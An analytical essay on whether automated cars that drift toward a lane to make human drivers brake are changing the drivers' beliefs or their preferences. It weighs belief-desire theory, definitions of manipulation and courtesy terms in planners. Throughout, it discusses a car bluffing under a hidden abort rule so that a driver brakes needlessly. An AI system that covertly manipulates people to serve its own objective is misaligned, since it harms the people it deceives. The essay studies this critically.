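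Preference-based persuasion can work even when the message contains no information. When a South African lender put a photograph of an attractive woman on its letters, the effect on applications was about as large as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points. People may also go out of their way to avoid such persuasion. Telling households a day in advance that a fund-raiser would visit reduced the share at home by 10% to 25%. People who cared only about the information could have listened and ignored it. A driver who changes lanes to avoid an automated car is a less clear case, because the car could also get in her way.

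### Where the line blurs

Beliefs change preferences between actions all the time. Before the drift, the driver would rather hold her speed, and afterwards she would rather brake, but only because of what she thinks each action will lead to. Finlay (2023), in *Motivation to the Means*, argues that desiring an end is enough to explain why someone is motivated to take the means. Rationalists such as Nagel and Korsgaard think the explanation also needs a faculty of practical reason. If Finlay is right, the driver's existing desire to avoid a close call and her new forecast are enough to motivate her to brake.

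The objection is harder to answer when it concerns outcomes. Suppose she gives a close call a penalty of 10, with 1 for the fright and 9 for the risk of a crash, because she thinks one close call in 1,000 ends in a crash and gives a crash a penalty of 9,000. If she comes to think the chance is about 2.1 in 1,000, the penalty for a close call rises to about 20. In the merge table this looks like a change in her preferences, but it came from a change in her belief about crashes. We could redraw the table with crashes as one of the outcomes, but then we could ask why she minds a crash. Eventually we would probably reach a preference that doesn't rest on a further belief, such as a dislike of pain. So beliefs and preferences are still different, but whether a change counts as one or the other depends on how finely we describe the outcomes.

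Sobel and Copp object to Smith's test for telling beliefs from desires, in which a belief is supposed to disappear when things appear contrary to it and a desire is not. An experienced driver who seems to see a puddle on a hot, dry road still believes that the road is dry, because she knows the puddle is an illusion. Smith could say that a belief disappears only when the person believes the contrary appearance, but then he would be using belief to define belief. Some desires also fail the test. A fair-weather football fan stops wanting her team to win when it starts losing, so her desire disappears as a belief is supposed to.

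These examples are a problem for a definition of the difference, but they don't show that there is none. Sobel and Copp themselves agree that different norms apply to beliefs and desires. Still, a driver who comes to think close calls are unavoidable in heavy traffic may stop minding them, so evidence can change what people want as well as what they expect.

Some mental states may be both beliefs and desires. Suppose a driver reads a sign on the back of a car thanking people for letting it in, and she judges that it would be rude not to. Her judgment could be both a belief about manners and a desire to let the car in. Smith thinks no state can be both, because the same contrary perception would have to remove it, as a belief, and leave it in place, as a desire. One reply is that the belief and the desire are about different things. She believes that she should let the car in, and she wants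 to let it in. Seeing that she hasn't yet done so gives her no reason to doubt that she should.

Smith could also win the argument just by defining desire too broadly. He uses the term "pro-attitude" to cover hopes, wishes and other states besides desires. According to lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, he has to be careful here, because if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then of course there is a desire whenever she acts.

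In his 1988 paper "Desire as Belief", David Lewis used decision theory to argue against the idea that a desire could be a belief about what is good. In a simplified version of his argument, how much the driver wants to let the car in equals her probability that letting it in would be good. She thinks there is an even chance that she will let it in and, independently, an even chance that doing so would be good, so her desire and her belief are both 0.5.

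She then learns that at least one of the two is true. Three of the four equally likely combinations remain, and letting the car in is good in two of them, so her belief rises to 2/3. Her desire should stay at 0.5, because it depends only on the cases in which she lets the car in, and she hasn't ruled out any of those. The belief and the desire now have different values, so they can't be the same thing.

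Huw Price replied in 1989 that the relevant belief is the conditional probability that letting the car in is good, given that she does so. That probability is 0.5 both before and after the news, so it still matches her desire. Lewis's supporters can answer that she has a constant desire to do what is good, and her beliefs determine which actions she considers good. The dispute concerns beliefs about what is good, so it affects the thank-you sign much more than the drift, because her forecast of where a car will go isn't a judgement of value.

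Habits don't fit well as either beliefs or preferences. A driver who has braked for 50 drifting cars may brake for the next one without predicting what it will do. A belief started the habit, but correcting that belief may no longer stop it, even if her dislike of close calls hasn't grown.

Robotics models don't always separate beliefs from preferences either. In BAIT, believing that the car will yield increases the weight a driver gives to making progress. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, add that an AI system may not represent a person's preferences and beliefs separately. It could then influence the person's mental state without doing anything researchers would recognise as planning to influence it.

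### The same brake from two causes

Even if the distinction is sound, an observer can't always tell from a driver's choices whether her belief or her preference has changed. Suppose she puts the probability p of a close call at 0.07 if she holds speed, and that braking has a penalty of 1 and a close call a penalty of 10. Holding speed has an expected penalty of 0.7, so she doesn't brake. If the automated car's drift raises p to 0.12, the expected penalty rises to 1.2 and she brakes. If p stays at 0.07 but her penalty for a close call rises to 20, the expected penalty is 1.4 and she also brakes.

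Watching her for longer may not help. Suppose researchers vary how unpleasant braking is, perhaps by putting another car close behind her, and find that she brakes whenever the penalty for braking is below 1.4. They now know that p multiplied by her penalty for a close call is 1.4. This rules out a p of 0.12 with a penalty of 10, but they can't tell a p of 0.14 with a penalty of 10 from a p of 0.07 with a penalty of 20, and more choices of the same kind would only confirm the product.

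A different kind of choice could distinguish a changed belief from a changed preference. In a simulator, researchers could offer the driver a bet that pays one point if the car enters when she holds her speed. They would cancel the bet if she brakes. The bet is worth 0.14 points to her in the first case and 0.07 in the second. This test works only if she values a point equally whether or not a car has just cut in front of her. The bet must also be small, or she might hold her speed to win it.

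This ambiguity is also how a driver's beliefs can end up in the reward function that a planner learns from recordings.

### Correct the belief, change the situation, wait

Experiments can also change one thing at a time after the driver has braked. The table shows the expected penalty for holding speed in each case. Braking still has a penalty of 1, so she brakes when the expected penalty for holding speed is higher than 1.

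| What happens next | If p had risen to 0.12 | If her penalty for a close call had risen to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The same car drifts again | 1.2, brakes | 1.4, brakes |
| She learns that the drift meant nothing, so p is 0.07 | 0.7, holds speed | 1.4, brakes |
| She learns that the car always drops back, so p is 0 | 0, holds speed | 0, holds speed |
| She meets another car, which she thinks has a 0.07 chance of entering | 0.7, holds speed | 1.4, brakes |

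The correction has to return her belief to where it was before the drift. If researchers instead tell her that the car always drops back, she will hold her speed however much she hates close calls, so the test can't distinguish the two explanations. It would also help to ask her for p after the correction, since she might not believe it.

Changing the situation can distinguish a changed belief from a changed preference because her penalty for a close call should apply to every car, while a belief about one car may not. But after one pushy car, a driver may expect all automated cars to be pushy, and her p for the next one would then be above 0.07. A habit of braking when a car drifts could also confuse the result. To rule this out, the other car shouldn't drift, and she should learn the odds in some other way. If she brakes only for cars that drift, even after learning that drifts mean nothing,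 habit is a plausible explanation.

Waiting to see whether an effect lasts is a weaker test of whether a belief or a preference has changed. A forecast about one car stops mattering once the car has gone, so an effect that lasts all week might suggest a change in preferences. However, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) cites evidence that advice from an AI system can change beliefs in ways that last after the adviser has gone. A change in preferences can also be brief. A driver who has just had a fright may hate close calls for ten minutes and then feel much as she did before.

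### Does it matter morally which one changes?

It can probably be wrong to change someone's beliefs even when the new beliefs are true, and it is probably sometimes acceptable to change her preferences.

A true belief can work as a threat. Suppose a driver brakes because she knows the car will enter her lane whatever she does. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of coercion as limiting someone's acceptable choices to one. Coercion leaves the victim able to reason and relies on her seeing that only one option is left. Any complaint the driver has would be that the car had no right to force its way in. She would have less reason to complain if the car's lane were ending and it was her turn to let someone in.

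A false belief can spare someone harm. Suppose an automated car detects debris in a human driver's lane before she can see it. The car edges toward her lane without intending to enter it. She thinks it is merging, so she brakes to let it in and avoids the debris. The car's designers may still owe her an explanation of why they didn't use an honest warning, such as hazard lights.

Changing preferences isn't always wrong. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic portrayals of the dangers of texting while driving. These may give people no new information, yet they don't clearly seem manipulative. A driving course that makes people care more about keeping a safe gap also seems harmless, especially if they signed up for it.

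The distinction does matter for working out how much harm the influence did. If a bluff makes the driver brake for no reason, the harm is 1 by her own standards, because her penalties haven't changed. Now suppose the car has first made her mind braking less, so that her penalty for it falls from 1 to 0.4. The harm from needless braking is then 1 by her old standards and 0.4 by her new ones. It's unclear which figure to use, because the lower one results from the car changing her standards.

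There is no neutral way to judge whether a system has harmed a person by changing her. Carroll and colleagues discuss comparing her with how she was before, but that would treat every change as a harm, even though people change anyway, often for the better. Some researchers instead estimate how she would have changed without the system, but someone has to decide what "without the system" means, and the changes that would have happened anyway may not be good. Another option is to ask people how they would like to be influenced, and afterwards whether they approve of the result.

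DellaVigna and Gentzkow likewise find welfare easier to judge in belief-based models. In the simplest case, with one rational receiver, a persuasive message can't leave her worse off on average. The public signalling scheme at the intersection is consistent with this, since a driver who knew the rule did exactly as well as she would have without signals. But a rational receiver takes into account how the sender chooses its messages. A driver facing a hidden abort rule can't, so the result doesn't apply to her and she may still brake unnecessarily.

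### Is edging into the lane manipulation?

There is no agreed definition of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says experts often define it as influencing someone in order to achieve a goal, without that person's full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments to lead people to beliefs they genuinely endorse, but the report calls this distinction contentious in practice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes manipulation as involving the deliberate subversion of honesty, transparency and autonomy, and treats deception as a special case of it. A drifting car doesn't fit either account neatly, because it provides evidence but no argument.

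Carroll and colleagues break the problem into four parts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence something if doing so can increase its own reward. A car that can merge sooner if another driver brakes has an incentive to make her brake. Whether it also has an incentive to change her belief depends on the causal diagram used to analyse it. The 2016 planner's model includes her braking but not her belief, so the analysis would find only an incentive to make her brake, even if in practice she brakes because her belief has changed. Some researchers have proposed leaving parts of a person's mental state out of a system's causal model so that the system doesn't plan to change them. But in the merge, the planner can still change the driver's belief by trying to make her brake.

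Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They also describe a more detailed definition by Ashton, which the merging car can satisfy without having a mind, provided its drift isn't an accidental wobble. The car could have stayed where it was, its sensors can detect the other driver's braking, its planner predicts that the drift will make her brake, and her braking benefits the car.

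Covertness is harder to assess. The driver can see the drift and may realise the car is trying to get her to brake, but she doesn't know what it would do if she held her speed. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness. If she knows about the influence, they would call it persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. They don't settle what a person must be unaware of for the influence to count as covert.

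The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics that people could reasonably call manipulative. Several are completely open, such as nagging someone continually or making it clear that you will sulk if she doesn't do what you want. A car that edges over and retreats every few seconds until the driver gives up would be doing something like nagging. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but warns that relying on it can sometimes backfire.

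Of the tactics on the list, the drift most resembles focusing someone's attention on an aspect of a choice that she fears and heightening that fear so that she changes her mind. A car that comes close makes holding speed look more frightening. But a driver can be more afraid because she thinks a close call is more likely, because she minds it more, or because she has started paying attention to it. We can recognise the tactic as manipulative without knowing which of these happened, so at least in this case the judgement doesn't depend on the difference between beliefs and preferences.

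Whether the car harms her depends on what we compare its behaviour with. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. By that test, the bluffing car's drift harms her, because it leaves her 1 worse off. If the car was going to enter anyway, an early, visible drift helps her compared with a sudden move, because she can brake for a penalty of 1 instead of suffering a close call with a penalty of 10. The merge as a whole still leaves her 1 worse off than if the car had not merged.

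Carroll and colleagues quote a definition of manipulation by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, which requires influence that is intentional, covert and exploits "decision-making vulnerabilities". It isn't clear that the bluff exploits any, since the driver's p of 0.3 may be the best estimate she can make from the drift alone. The car takes advantage of her ignorance of its rule, not a flaw in her reasoning. We could count ignorance as a vulnerability, but everyone is ignorant of something, so the requirement would then exclude very little.

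*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes an influential alternative that treats manipulation as trickery, meaning an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be norms of belief, desire or emotion. The driver's belief fits her evidence but is wrong about this car, so whether the bluff counts as manipulation again depends on which norm we choose. The paper argues that the trickery account fails.

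### "Drivers do this to each other every day"

Human drivers creep forward, edge over and leave others unsure what they will do, and hardly anyone calls it manipulation. Traffic would probably be slower if they didn't. An automated car can't avoid influencing what people believe, because they will draw conclusions from whatever it does. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about proposals to call all intentional influence manipulative. They argue that almost any AI system that interacts with people will influence them, and that some, such as software that chooses maths exercises, would be useless if they didn't.

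This is a good reply to people who object to all influence, but a much weaker defence of the hidden abort rule. A common practice can still be unfair, as tailgating is. Drivers also tolerate others edging in partly because they may need to do the same another day. They have no such arrangement with a manufacturer that has tested how people react and applies one rule in every car it sells.

People may also respond differently to a machine than to a person. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani et al., 2026) reports that users often see physical robots as intentional agents, and suggests that this could make users easier to influence. Its evidence comes mostly from social robots, and the studies of trust disagree. In one experiment, for example, participants trusted a robot no more than a smart speaker. So we can't assume that drivers see more purpose in an automated car's drift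 than in a human driver's.

The comparison with human drivers is most useful for deciding what to expect of automated cars. If a car edges in only where a considerate driver would, and with the same intent, it is hard to say what is wrong with its behaviour. This defence doesn't apply to a car that makes the same movement without that intent.

### Counting the cost to the driver

A car can influence people less selfishly if its planner counts what the influence costs them. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, add a courtesy term to the car's objective:

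total cost = car's own cost + λ × courtesy cost

courtesy cost = the larger of 0 and (driver's cost − driver's cost in the alternative)

The alternative is a world in which the car doesn't inconvenience her, or at least doesn't add to her inconvenience. λ sets how much weight the car gives to the difference. The car incurs a penalty for leaving her worse off than in the alternative, but no reward for leaving her better off. Sun and colleagues base this on the finding that people give more weight to losses than to gains.

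In the merge, the human driver would have driven on at a cost of 0, so making her brake has a courtesy cost of 1, which the car multiplies by λ. Suppose waiting has a cost of 1 for the car. If λ is 0.5, merging has a cost of 0.5, so the car merges. If λ is 2, merging has a cost of 2, so it waits.

Sun and colleagues consider three baselines for measuring how much an automated car inconveniences another driver: the car isn't there, the car does everything it can to help her, or the car keeps its speed. All three give the same result in a simple merge, but they differ when the driver is turning right at an intersection and the car is coming straight on from her left. If the car would otherwise have kept its speed, she would have had to slow down anyway, so the car adds no inconvenience by going first. Under the other two baselines, she would have turned without waiting, so a courteous car slows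 to let her do that. The planner can't choose the baseline by itself, so its designers have to decide what the driver is entitled to.

In the simulations, a car with no courtesy term merged into a small gap and made the driver brake. As λ, the weight on that term, rose, the car left a larger gap, until she could keep her speed. When she started out slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind her. In one simulation, it backed up to block a third vehicle until she had passed. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be practical on a road.

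Sun and colleagues also tested whether the courtesy term helps to describe human drivers. They fitted cost functions with and without it to 100 of 153 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 in California, then predicted the other 53. The version with courtesy produced paths much closer to the real ones. This suggests that people take account of the drivers behind them, though they may also leave space to protect themselves. Sun and colleagues warn that copying human drivers may not give a car the right objective, and they have no general method for choosing λ or for being courteous to many people at once.

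The courtesy term is the same for honest and dishonest influence. If the other driver brakes, the courtesy cost is 1 whether the car would have forced its way in or was bluffing and would have dropped back. A bluffing car with a low λ could therefore count as reasonably polite.

Sun and colleagues' planner can also leave out the inconvenience caused by a false belief because, like the 2016 planner, it assumes that the driver responds to the car's actual plan. If the car drifts to the line and then returns to its lane, the planner counts no inconvenience unless the drift itself brings the car too close. A real driver who expects the car to enter their lane would brake, an inconvenience of 1 that the planner does not count.

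To include that harm, the planner would have to predict her response from her beliefs and value the result by her preferences, so it would need separate estimates of the two. If a driver's p multiplied by her penalty for a close call is 1.4, the planner can predict when she will brake, but it can't determine whether the penalty to her from cutting in front of her would be 10 or 20.
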